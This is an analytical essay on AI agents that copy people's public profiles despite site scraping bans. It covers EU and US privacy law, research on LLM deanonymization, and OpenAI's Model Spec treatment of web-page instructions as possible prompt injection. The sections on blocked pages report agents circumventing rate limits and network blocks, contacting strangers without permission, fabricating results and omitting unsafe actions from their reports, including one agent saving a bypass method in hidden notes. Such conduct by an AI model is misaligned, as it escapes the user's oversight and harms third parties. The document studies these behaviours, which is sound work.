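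This means a platform could weaken its members' rights against other companies just by adding a sentence about scraping to its help pages. The EDPB's reasoning also depends on whether members know about the restrictions, and few runners have opened a robots.txt file. A notice above the member directory is better evidence of what they expect. However, on the separate question of collecting no more data than necessary, the EDPB tells AI developers to exclude sites that use technical means to clearly oppose scraping, and this advice doesn't depend on whether members knew.

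The company would also have to tell the runners that it was using their data. The GDPR makes an exception where telling people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as it might for a developer with millions of old forum posts. By contrast, the EDPB says that a developer should inform each member of a closed group of 5,000 people if it has their names and email addresses. Informing 400 runners would be easier still. When a company uses the data to contact someone, the GDPR requires it to give them this information, including where the data came from, no later than the first message. The race invitation would therefore have to say that the company had copied the runner's profile from the fitness site.

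Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, sexual orientation or political opinions. Collecting it is forbidden unless an exception applies, for instance if the person gave explicit consent or manifestly made the information public. A training log can easily contain such data. A runner might write that she is starting again after chemotherapy, and an agent that copied whole profiles would collect that too.

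The EDPB is prepared to be more lenient about sensitive data that an AI developer collects by accident, because a court ruling on search engines took account of what the operator could realistically control. The developer must have tried to filter such data out beforehand, and must delete any that gets through as soon as it notices. An agent has less need of this leniency, because it reads each of the 400 profiles to fill in the columns and can leave out any mention of chemotherapy.

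The rules may soon loosen for AI developers. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that EU member states support changes to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for AI training and remove the unconditional right to object. These changes are still proposals, and because they concern training, they would help little if a company scrapes runners' data to sell them race entries.

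### "Publicly available" in American state law

Several American states have privacy laws, but these exclude most of what a scraper would find on a public page. California's Consumer Privacy Act does not cover information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. Virginia's law has much the same exception. Neither exception covers information that the person has restricted to a specific audience, so the laws still protect a workout that a runner shows only to her friends, but not one she leaves open to everyone.

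A scraping ban makes no obvious difference to these exceptions. They depend on how the information became public, whereas the European test also considers what the person expected to happen to it afterwards. If a race company copied 400 open profiles from a site with the words "to protect our members" on every page, the information would still be "publicly available". The company might break its contract with the site, as hiQ did with LinkedIn, but the runners could not sue over that breach.

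Illinois is the best-known exception. BIPA, the biometric law that the ACLU used against Clearview, requires written notice and a written release before anyone collects a scan of a person's face geometry, and it has no general exemption for photos that are already public. It covers individuals as well as companies, so a person who had an agent measure the faces in a club's race photos could in principle break it. But the law would not help a runner whose name, employer and route ended up in a spreadsheet.

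Most private users, such as someone inviting a running club to a race, fall outside the general state privacy laws. California's law applies mainly to businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million or that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 people or households.

### One profile or 400

European law also treats private people differently from companies, though in another way. The GDPR does not apply to a person who handles data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this household exemption, anyone with an address book would need a legal basis for each entry. The exemption dates from the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which gave private correspondence and keeping records of addresses as examples of such activity.

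Two judgments of the Court of Justice set the limits of the household exemption. The first, *Lindqvist* (2003), concerned a church volunteer in Sweden who made web pages at home about herself and 18 parish colleagues. She described their jobs and hobbies with mild humour, gave some of their phone numbers, and mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. Despite her friendly purpose, the Court held that the exemption did not apply, because it covers private and family life, which does not include publishing data on the internet for an indefinite number of people.

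In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man installed a camera on his house after repeated attacks on his family and home. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. When someone broke a window, the recording helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged its legality. The Court held that the filming was not "purely" personal, because the camera pointed outwards from his property and covered part of a public space. The exemption for purely personal activity therefore did not apply, but data protection law still allowed a court to weigh his interest in protecting his family. The Court did not say that he had to remove the camera.

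Neither judgment set a maximum number of people. Lindqvist lost the exemption over 18 colleagues, while somebody with 800 names in a private address book presumably keeps it. What mattered was the audience in one case and the reach of the camera in the other. An agent's user might therefore be in any of these positions:

| What the user does | Does the household exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| Has the agent check whether an old friend still runs | Almost certainly |
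| Keeps a private list of 400 club members to invite them to an informal run | Arguable |
| Uses the same list to sell race entries | No, because the purpose is commercial |
| Posts the list on a public web page | No, for the same reason as in *Lindqvist* |

The informal run is the hard case because the user is a private person who makes no money and shows the list to nobody, which is close to keeping an address book. The 1995 examples also predate social networks, and the GDPR's preamble now lists "social networking and online activity" among the activities that can fall within the exemption. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2019) argued that regulators had overlooked this change. The law firm Noerr argues for a wider reading in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, and points out that the blurring of houses that German regulators once demanded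 of Google Street View now looks excessive.

Regulators, however, still read the exemption narrowly. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted in October, accepts that a person may record a video and share it with a family member or friend, but the exemption ends when the wearer posts the video on a public account or records for professional or political purposes. The 400 runners also resemble the passers-by in front of Ryneš's house, because most of them have no part in the user's private life and the agent goes out to collect data about them. The number of runners matters indirectly, since hardly anyone is friends with 400 members of the same club.

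A court that cared mainly about where the spreadsheet ends up would probably exempt the user, but one that followed *Ryneš* closely might not. Without the exemption, the user could still claim a legitimate interest in inviting people to a run but, like the race company, would have difficulty explaining why the list includes employers.

### Who is responsible for the agent's collection?

Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the personal data. A "processor" handles data on the controller's behalf and has fewer duties. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applied these roles to AI agents in its guide *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. It treats an agent as a means that a controller chooses, much like other software. A race company that used an agent to collect the runners' profiles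 would therefore be responsible for the collection, and the AI company that ran the agent for it would normally be its processor.

The company could not excuse a spreadsheet containing too much data by saying that the agent chose what to copy. The AEPD warns that agents can take in more kinds of data, and data about more people, than a task requires. In its example, an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could download the whole list, exposing every other guest, or ask the organiser about that one employee. The AEPD adds that a person doing the check would face the same choice, and that the outcome depends on the instructions they receive.

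Britain's regulator, the ICO, reached a similar view in a January 2026 report on agents. It said organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems. It was less sure how to divide that responsibility, and listed the question of who holds the controller and processor roles along the supply chain among the new risks. The report's authority is also limited because it states that it is not guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* points out. G7 privacy regulators also discussed agents in 2026 but issued no joint statement on them, according to A&O Shearman's *G7 data protection and privacy authorities discuss key data protection issues*.

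None of this settles who is responsible when the user is a private person. The AEPD expressly left domestic use out of its guide. The closest official answer is the EDPB's view of smart glasses, which also let a private person collect data about strangers with a company's help. Even if the wearer is exempt, the company that provides the glasses or their AI features is subject to the GDPR. It may be a controller when, for example, its AI analyses an image of other people to answer the wearer's question. It then has to meet its own obligations to those people and should not rely on the wearer to do so.

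The company behind a consumer agent does something similar when its model reads 400 profiles to fill in a user's spreadsheet. By analogy, it would need its own legal basis and would have to consider how to inform the runners. But it has a better argument than the maker of the glasses that it is only a processor, since the user has told the agent which site to visit, whose profiles to open and which columns to fill. If that argument succeeded and the user was exempt, the company would have to keep the data secure, but nobody would need a legal basis for processing the runners' data or have to inform them about it. A regulator would have good reason to resist that outcome, though the text of the GDPR does not clearly rule it out.

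A developer that only supplies the model to a separate deployer, and never receives the pages the agent reads, has little control over any particular collection of data. A developer that runs the model on its own servers usually handles the profiles on the deployer's behalf. It becomes responsible in its own right if it uses them for its own purposes, such as training the next model.

On December 4, 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had intended to train models on data that agents extracted from users' private messaging services. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) records the companies' commitment to drop the plan. The regulator was concerned about the people who write to an agent's user, since they are unlikely to know that an agent can read their messages. Its objection is weaker for public profiles.

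### Where the law leaves the runners to the ban

If the race company is in Europe, the runners have rights against it whether or not the fitness site allows scraping, so the company's agent has a reason to leave out the runners' employers and routes.

A private user in Ohio who has an agent copy the same 400 public profiles probably breaks no privacy statute. The site's terms may be the only rule against it. The runners can't enforce those terms, and the site may never notice copying on such a small scale. Runners in Europe are nearly as exposed if the user falls under the household exemption, unless a regulator holds the agent's provider responsible.

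The fact that a collection is legal is weaker evidence than usual that it is harmless. The legislators who exempted address books in 1995 could assume that a private person would know most of the people in hers and would write down each entry herself. That assumption no longer holds for an agent's user. But the legislators left some of this freedom deliberately. An agent that refused to compile any private list of names would be stricter than European law, which was never meant to stop people from keeping their friends' addresses.

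## What do AI agents do with other people's profiles, and when a site refuses them?

The law rarely stops a private user from having an agent copy public profiles, so what happens to the 400 runners depends largely on the agent. Agents can do more than copy profiles. In experiments published in 2026, they worked out the real names of people who had posted under pseudonyms, sometimes when the task didn't require it. Developers have written rules about personal information and about instructions on web pages, but agents don't always follow them. The best evidence on how agents react to being blocked comes from tests in which a page or file was unavailable.

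### Names behind pseudonyms

Some members of the running club probably log their workouts under a nickname. The user has asked for names and employers, so an agent could fill in their rows only by working out who they are. Until recently, this kind of re-identification required a patient investigator.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could deanonymize people on its own. Their main subjects were 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers used these links to know who each user was. They condensed each person's comments into a short description, removed names, handles and personal web addresses, and gave the result to an agent that could search the web.

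The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and declined to guess the rest, so 90 percent of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, whereas a human investigator might need hours. At that price, trying to identify 50 runners who use nicknames would cost $50 to $200.

The success rate would probably be lower for the runners. People who link to their LinkedIn page from a forum are not hiding who they are, and they may also reveal more about themselves in their comments. Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. In two smaller tests on Reddit users, the agent identified between 25 and 52 percent of them, and between 72 and 90 percent of its answers were right.

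The researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses, unlike the success rate, should carry over to ordinary accounts, because a careful attacker declines to answer when the evidence is weak. Even if that is true, the agent's answers would be less reliable if it identified fewer people correctly. If it had made the same 25 mistakes but recognised only 50 people, a third of the names it gave would have been wrong. A wrong name also harms a stranger, who could be linked to another woman's running route or, worse, that woman's posts about her divorce.

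The same team also had the agent try to identify scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details to protect them. Anthropic had interviewed 125 scientists about how they used AI, and the agent tried to identify 33 who had talked about their past research. It named 9 correctly, as far as the researchers could tell from checking the matches by hand, and gave two other names that conflicted with the transcripts. In the remaining 22 cases the agent refused or gave no answer. Lermen and colleagues count these together, so it is unclear how many scientists the model's safeguards protected. An earlier researcher, Li, had identified 6 of 24 scientists from the same interviews, but had needed to disguise the task to get past the safeguards, which Lermen's team did not need to do.

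For larger collections, the researchers built a system that compares thousands of accounts at once, and set it to answer only when it would be right 99 percent of the time. It matched 45.1 percent of the Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1 percent for an older method without language models. It linked only 2.8 percent of Reddit users across film discussion groups, while the older method linked none. People presumably reveal less about themselves when they discuss films than when they discuss their jobs.

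Lermen and colleagues conclude that the practical obscurity of pseudonymous accounts "no longer holds". That is fair for people who have written a lot about their work under one name, but too strong for the film fans, about 97 percent of whom remained unmatched at that level of certainty. A runner who posts only distances and times may be safe for now, but one who also mentions her laboratory and home town probably isn't.

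### Identifying people without being asked

The Hacker News agent had instructions to identify people. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also examines cases where the user has asked for something else.

Ko and colleagues first repeated a well-known demonstration. Netflix had released its subscribers' film ratings without names, and in 2008 two researchers showed that anyone who knew a few of a person's ratings could often find that person's record. Ko and colleagues gave agents a few slightly altered ratings from one subscriber and 1,000 anonymous records, including that subscriber's. In the hardest version, with only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 percent for the 2008 method.

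Only GPT-5 had such a large advantage, and only with two ratings. Given the same two ratings, Claude 4.5 found the right record 53.3 percent of the time, slightly less often than the 2008 method, and its results varied widely between repetitions. Adjusting the older method's tolerance for mismatched dates raised its score to 60.2 percent. With four ratings, both agents beat the older method by a few percentage points, and with eight, all three succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. The skill required has changed more than the success rates. A specialist had to design and tune the 2008 method, but the agents worked from general instructions in plain English.

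A second test used search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006, also without names. From more than 1.6 million long histories that mentioned places, the researchers chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same towns, jobs or unusual interests. An agent with web access identified 10 of the people, and the researchers confirmed each match against public records. Because they had picked histories rich in clues, this one-in-four success rate is not an estimate for ordinary users. But the ten people's old searches about illness, debt or family trouble could now be tied to their names.

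Ko and colleagues created InferLink, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which each task supplied one anonymous source and one with names, with overlapping clues. Some tasks asked the agent to identify someone, while others asked only for a harmless analysis. Claude 4.5 connected the anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 harmless tasks, though these didn't ask for anyone's identity. When the user asked for an identity, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20 tasks.

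Every InferLink task contained exactly one correct match, which is rarely true of real files, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents identify people in everyday use. They do show that an agent can identify someone even when the user has no bad motive. Suppose an office manager gives an agent a staff list and a page of public training logs, and asks only how many colleagues might join a company run. The agent could reply that the runner who posts as "nightowl" is almost certainly Priya in accounts, who chose the nickname so that colleagues wouldn't find her log.

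A deployer can reduce this risk by adding a privacy instruction to the agent's setup. When Ko and colleagues did this, the agent identified fewer people in InferLink but also performed worse on its assigned tasks. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because matching records is often part of legitimate work, such as removing duplicates from a mailing list.

### What privacy benchmarks measure

Most privacy benchmarks for agents test something narrower. According to Ko and colleagues, some earlier benchmarks test whether a model understands which disclosures suit which setting, an idea taken from contextual integrity. Others give an agent an ordinary task involving sensitive data and check whether it uses or reveals more than the task needs. Still others test whether an attacker can trick the agent into leaking data.

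An agent could do well on all of these and still name Priya. It would have made the connection itself, without revealing anything written in either file.

A test of whether an agent takes more information than the task needs would also miss much of the problem with the running club spreadsheet, because the user asked for employers and usual routes. To catch the problem, a benchmark would have to assess the request itself, for instance whether a race invitation needs an employer column. It would also have to mark down agents that refused harmless requests, since an agent that never opened a profile would otherwise get a perfect score.

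### OpenAI's rule on web pages

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules that nobody can override come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and then by guidelines that can easily be overridden. Text on a web page has no authority, so the model should treat any instruction it reads there as information.

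The main reason is prompt injection, in which someone plants text to hijack a model that reads it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a web page asks visiting language models to include a certain link in their answers, and the model should leave the link out. A scraping ban has an honest purpose, but it looks much like an injection to the model, since both are text from an outsider about what the model should do.

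Users can give such text authority, even without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the instructions file in the project. In less obvious cases, OpenAI asks the model to use judgement, ignoring instructions unrelated to the task and following those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should make its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption" in its answer.

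A scraping ban doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The ban is directly relevant to the task, so the agent can't ignore it as irrelevant. But a user who asks for 400 profiles is very unlikely to have intended the agent to follow a rule against collecting them, and may not know the rule exists. Under the most natural reading of the scheme, the agent may go ahead but should at least tell the user about the ban.

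Other parts of the document could give the ban indirect weight. OpenAI tells its models to stay within applicable law, and what is lawful in Europe may depend on what the runners could expect. It also asks them to prefer methods that cause little disruption to people other than the user. In one example, a user asks to see a news article behind a paywall, and the correct answer is that the model can't bypass paywalls. That example falls under a rule protecting creators' rights, and the privacy section has no matching example in which a site is trying to protect its members.

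### Estate agents and company staff

Users and developers can't override OpenAI's privacy rule, which bars a model from providing private or sensitive information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". The company therefore rejects the argument that Clearview and the OkCupid students relied on. What counts as private depends partly on context. The model should give out a mayor's office number, for example, but not her personal mobile number.

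Two of OpenAI's examples concern lists of people. In the first, a user asks for estate agents who specialise in homes in Plano, Texas. The model should supply names and contact details, which estate agents advertise so that strangers will call them. OpenAI counts refusing on privacy grounds as a violation.

In the second, a user wants to approach the employees of a company called Acme about a business partnership and asks for everyone's email address, home address, phone number, Social Security number and credit card details. The model should decline to provide the private details and suggest a better way to make contact. A flat refusal counts as a violation here too, as does a plan to scrape LinkedIn for the names of Acme's staff, guess their email addresses and then search for their home addresses and financial details.

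The Acme example is weaker evidence of a rule against scraping LinkedIn than it may appear. The bad reply starts with a list of names and ends with a search for card numbers. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the list alone would have been a violation, and it doesn't mention LinkedIn's terms of service. Since the example illustrates the privacy rule, OpenAI seems to object to what the model would do to Acme's employees, whether or not LinkedIn bans scraping.

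Compiling such a list is ordinary business in some industries. *LinkedIn Battles Online Scrapers in Perpetual Struggle Over Data*, from Bloomberg Government, quotes Austin Chambers, a lawyer who says that salespeople very commonly buy lists of people employed in the industries they sell to. LinkedIn objects that scrapers use the data "in ways our members have not agreed to". A model that generalized from the Acme example would refuse work that many sales teams pay for, while one that read it narrowly would refuse only to collect home addresses and card numbers.

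The running club falls between the two examples. Members who race under their own names might not mind appearing on a list, though unlike the estate agents, they aren't advertising for calls. A member's usual route and running time are more like a home address, because they show where and when to find someone. A model that followed the privacy rule carefully would probably provide the names and leave out the routes. It's unclear from OpenAI's examples whether the model should include employers.

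### The 2026 editions and Anthropic's approach

OpenAI revised the Model Spec twice in the second half of 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes the August 18 edition as mainly clarifying how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and adding a section on being clear about their own limits. It lists no change to privacy or web content, although it mentions a few other small edits.

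The October 29 revision was larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The revision reorganised the Model Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

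The emphasis on norms could matter for profiles because contextual integrity is also based on norms. A model that takes norms seriously has a reason to consider what runners expect of one another. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and that mainly means the intent of the person giving the instructions. The model would still have to weigh the runners' expectations against the user's request.

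The older rules have probably survived in substance. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged them philosophically and practically similar. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The Acme example from the earlier edition has the same flaw, since few people need to be told that a model shouldn't look for strangers' card numbers. An example in which the user wanted only names and employers would have been more instructive.

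Anthropic takes the same view of instructions on web pages, but its constitution relies more on the model's judgement about outsiders. OpenAI's privacy rule is more specific, so its models' behaviour is easier to predict when a request resembles one of the rule's examples. Anthropic's approach could cover people no example mentions, like the runners, but users would find it harder to predict where Claude would stop.

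Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 edition that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the sentence is still there a year later. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, also reports significant gaps despite developers' promises.

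### When a page won't load

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents behave when something blocks their task. The Cornell University team gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address, and then simulated one of several errors: the file or page didn't exist, the agent lacked permission to open it, or the site had received too many requests. The users' requests were harmless, and nobody tried to trick the agents.

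Out of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.85 percent) included at least one unsafe action that the researchers rated as medium or high severity. These actions included searching unrelated private files, weakening security settings and inventing results. Many had nothing to do with other people's data. When a site had limited the agent's requests, 92 percent of runs included an unsafe action, compared with 14 percent when a page loaded but lacked some of the requested details.

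The agents told the user about only half of these actions. Their final reports left out 41 percent even of the unsafe actions they had completed, so the user would often not have known how the agent got its answer.

Language models did most of the grading, and the researchers checked it in several ways. Human experts agreed with the grader's choice of category 96.5 percent of the time. In a sample of runs, a second model agreed with the first 82 percent of the time on whether a run contained unsafe behaviour, so a different grader could shift the headline figure somewhat. In 406 successful runs without an error, the grader found one medium-severity action and none of high severity, so it was not simply treating normal work as dangerous.

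### Personal data that nobody requested

One category in Jha and colleagues' study, scraped data disclosure, is especially relevant to profiles. It covers cases in which an agent collects personal details about someone from the web and shows them to a user who didn't ask for them. For example, an agent that can't find a researcher's data file might report the researcher's private email address instead.

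With GPT-5, the researchers counted 20 such cases of medium or high severity, all in the 552 runs where a web page was missing or the site had limited requests. That is under 4 percent of those runs. They ran GPT-5 inside four agent systems, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working. HAL Generalist Agent accounted for 15 of the 20 cases, Magentic-One accounted for the other five, and the remaining two systems had none. Since the model was the same each time, much of the difference must come from the surrounding software, which a deployer can choose or change.

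Agents were much more likely to turn to other people for help. In 192 cases, GPT-5 contacted a third party without permission, prepared to do so or gathered contact details for that purpose. In one run, the agent had to analyse a data file on a site that kept rejecting its requests. It widened its search until it found the site owner's CV, then used the email address on it to ask her for the file. It then began looking through her code repositories. The email tool was simulated, so the message was not delivered. With a real tool, the owner would have received a request from a stranger's AI agent because she had published her CV for employers.

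This kind of behaviour can also hurt the user. While the team was setting up the study, an agent running GPT-5.2 was asked for one text file from a researcher's website. The file didn't exist, and when the agent couldn't find it, it downloaded every text file from the researcher's public code repositories. One of them contained test questions for AI safety research, including requests for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the incident eventually involved the university's administration and campus security.

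Under the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules, an agent that can't finish a task within the agreed scope should tell the user and ask before going further. OpenAI added that principle in September 2025, along with one on communicating side effects. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released later, reported 42 and 44 percent of their completed unsafe actions, while the older GPT-5 reported 74 percent. The newer models had fewer runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but disclosure was still unreliable after OpenAI published these principles.

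### Errors compared with stated bans

The agents often worked around rate limits, but a site may limit requests only because its server is busy, and a page can be missing without anyone objecting to the agent's visit. Neither error message contains a ban or any mention of people who could be harmed. A good human assistant might also look for another copy of a missing file. Jha and colleagues' results are therefore only indirect evidence of how an agent would respond to a fitness site that forbids scraping "to protect our members".

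The results could make agents look worse than they would be with a written ban. The fitness site's ban gives agents a reason to stop, and a model trained on many human discussions of privacy may respond to a reason even if it wouldn't respond to an error code. But the results could also make agents look better than they would be with a ban, because an error interrupts the task, whereas a page with a ban at the bottom usually loads normally. An agent could copy all 400 profiles without doing anything unusual, so it might not report anything.

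The two scenarios in the study that came closest to a clear refusal took place on the user's own computer, where the agent wasn't allowed to read a file the user had asked about. It took unsafe actions in 80 percent of runs in one and 89 percent in the other. But its setup let it obtain administrator rights without a password, and it may have inferred that a user who wanted the file was entitled to it. The user of the running club agent has no comparable claim to the runners' data.

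A smaller test with Claude Opus 4.8 shows how a product's settings can affect an agent's response. In one run, the agent discovered that its network was blocking a website, recorded this and stopped. But a mode that keeps it working until it reaches a goal prompted it to continue, and it found a way around the block. In its final answer, it told the user about the workaround but not that it had saved the method in notes for future sessions. Of the 80 runs, 53 included at least one unsafe action, about the same proportion as in the main study, though Opus 4.8 disclosed a larger share of its unsafe actions, about two-thirds.

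The agent had responded cautiously at first in that run. The researchers counted 52 unsafe behaviours with the persistent mode on and 39 without it. A user or deployer who turns on such a mode to avoid being interrupted may also make the agent less willing to accept a refusal.

### Newer models and simple limits

Developers have already replaced many of the models in these studies, so the exact percentages may no longer apply. For example, OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and started rolling out GPT-5.6 in July, according to its release notes. But the trend gives little reason to expect that greater ability will solve the problem. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, five of the 13 types of unsafe behaviour became steadily more common with each more capable model, including searching the web far beyond the task and getting around access restrictions. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason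 didn't reduce unsafe behaviour either.

More capable models are better at finding a way to finish a job, which is also why people want them. Whether they do this against a site operator's wishes depends on what developers train them to do when they are stuck, and developers could train later models to stop and ask. Jha and colleagues ran the newer models too few times to show that the trend is general, and none of those runs included a written ban.

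A deployer might instead limit how many steps an agent can take, since runs with unsafe actions tended to be longer. The researchers estimated that stopping agents after five steps would have prevented half of the unsafe runs but cut short more than a third of the safe, successful ones. A limit of 20 steps would have interrupted only 4 percent of the safe, successful runs, but prevented only 5 percent of the unsafe ones.

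A limit on how many steps an agent can take would stop it from opening 400 profiles one at a time, which takes hundreds of steps, but it would also stop an agent from comparing the prices of 400 running shoes. And an agent could stay under the limit by writing a short program to fetch all the profiles.

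## Should an agent defer to the ban for the sake of the people behind it?

Developers have to decide whether to train an agent to stop at a scraping ban that may protect other people. The agent could defer to the ban, or it could do what the user asked and leave other people's protection to the law. It could also judge the harm for itself and disregard the ban, or treat the ban as evidence about the harm. The running club is a useful test of these options because the user means no harm and the fitness site says its ban protects its members.

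### Deferring to the ban

An agent can't practically ask the runners what they want, because it would have to message 400 strangers about a file that doesn't exist yet, and most of them wouldn't answer. Someone else has to represent them, and the site's operator has at least taken a position by banning scraping.

The operator probably also knows more about the risks than the agent, which sees only one user's polite request. The operator's staff may have read complaints from members who were followed home, and they can see when a hundred new accounts start opening the same profiles.

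Copying is also hard to undo, so an agent that copies the data when it shouldn't makes a worse mistake than one that stops needlessly. The runners can't get their data back, because they don't know that the file exists. If the agent stops needlessly, the user loses some time but can still ask the club's organiser to pass on the invitation.

Small requests also add up. If a million users each ask for 100 profiles, their agents will make a million files containing 100 million records. Suppose, hypothetically, that one file in 10,000 reaches somebody who misuses it. Each user's own file would almost certainly do no harm, but 100 files, containing 10,000 records, would be misused.

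Most of this argument has nothing to do with the ban, however. On a fitness site without one, the runners are just as hard to ask, the copy is just as permanent, and a million small requests produce the same total. These are reasons to be careful with people's data on any site. Only the operator's knowledge of the risks is a reason to pay attention to the ban itself, and operators don't always use that knowledge to benefit their members. In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog argue that companies fighting scrapers often use privacy as a pretext for seeking a competitive advantage. An honest operator's knowledge makes the ban worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show that the agent should always obey it.

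### Privacy as something people share

The point about small requests has a basis in economics. A public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they help provide it. *Privacy as a Public Good* (Fairfield and Engel, 2015) argues that privacy is partly a public good, because people who are careless with data expose others as well as themselves. For example, the Facebook users who took Kogan's quiz exposed their friends' data to the app. Standard economic theory predicts that people in this situation will have too little privacy, even if they all value it equally.

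An agent's user is in a similar position. She may care about privacy and still ask for the spreadsheet, because going without it would hardly change how exposed the runners are.

Fairfield and Engel find reason for hope in experiments, where people cooperate to provide public goods at rates well above what the theory predicts. Communication, framing and sanctions can help them do so. A notice above a member directory is a weak form of communication and framing, since it reminds visitors that other people have something at stake. A rule set by the agent's developer could do more because it would apply to all the agent's users at once, so no user would have to wonder whether she was the only one holding back.

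The comparison with public goods fails in two ways. The players in those experiments benefit from the good they pay for, but a user who doesn't run loses nothing when runners become easier to find, just as a factory owner who lives upwind of the town doesn't breathe the smoke. A runner can also hide her own profile, while a resident of the town can't opt out of dirty air on her own. Regan (2016), in *Response to Privacy as a Public Good*, adds that the role of the platforms where groups meet needs more analysis. That matters for scraping bans because the platform writes the rules and may sell the data.

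*Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons* (Hirsch, 2016) compares users' trust to a fishery, which can recover from some exploitation but collapses under too much. Hirsch was writing about digital companies that profit from people's data, but agents could do the same kind of damage. If runners learned that agents were routinely copying their logs, many might stop posting, and later users would find little to collect. However, the comparison supports limiting how much agents collect rather than banning collection altogether.

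Even if an agent could ask the runners, their answers might not settle the matter. Viljoen (2021) argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that privacy law concentrates on the "vertical" relation between a person and whoever collects her data, and neglects the "horizontal" relation between that person and everyone else her data reveals something about.

Her example is an imaginary company that helps the police recognise gang tattoos. In one version, the company gets a photo of Adam's tattoo that the authorities took while he was in custody. The police later detain Ben because he has the same tattoo. A right to refuse would have protected both men, since Adam would presumably have used it. In the other version, Adam regrets his time in a gang, so he uploads a photo of the tattoo himself and labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. Adam has nothing to complain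 about in this version, but the police still detain Ben.

A runner could be in Ben's position. Suppose 390 members of the club agreed to share their routes and ten refused. If the shared routes showed that the club meets by the canal at six on Tuesdays, anyone who knew that one of the ten belonged to the club would know where to look for her.

Viljoen therefore gives an agent a reason to consider people outside the file, whose interests neither the members' consent nor the platform's ban covers. But she is mainly concerned with companies that learn from data about some people in order to act on others, and a list used only to send race invitations affects few people who aren't on it. An agent also can't apply her remedy, which is for democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are acceptable, because no such institution will have ruled on a running club's spreadsheet before the user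 needs it.

### Serving the user

The opposing view is that an agent should do whatever its user could lawfully do herself. She could open all 400 profiles and take notes, and nobody would expect her browser to stop her. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has called scraping "simply machine-automated web browsing", a description that Solove and Hartzog quote and disagree with. An agent's refusal would also be hardest on users without much money. A sports company can buy a list of runners from a data vendor, but a volunteer who organises a charity race probably can't afford one.

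On this view, protecting the runners is a job for the law. Legislators debate in public and hear from both sides, and voters can remove them. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain lists makes a rule for millions of people without any of those checks.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) similarly argues that developers should train an agent to be loyal to its principal except where its actions would break the law. It warns particularly about hidden instructions. If a shopping agent secretly follows the deploying company's instructions, the user may get an item that meets his requirements but lose some of the benefit he was entitled to. By the same reasoning, an agent that left the routes out of the spreadsheet without saying so would be disloyal to its user, even if it was right to leave them out.

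The comparison with looking by hand is sound for five profiles, which the user would probably have opened anyway, but much weaker for 400. Solove and Hartzog reply to the Electronic Frontier Foundation that scraping is so cheap and easy that the difference in risk becomes "a difference in kind". Most people filling in the spreadsheet by hand would give up long before the 400th profile, and the runners have benefited from that until now.

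If the matter were left to the law, the people whose data is scraped would often go unprotected. Privacy statutes contain exemptions for private users, and Solove and Hartzog find that most American privacy torts (wrongs for which one person can sue another) don't apply well to scraping. A claim for intrusion would probably fail because the pages were public. A claim for disclosing private facts requires the scraper to spread the information widely, and a user who keeps a spreadsheet to herself hasn't done that.

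### What human agents and lawyers owe outsiders

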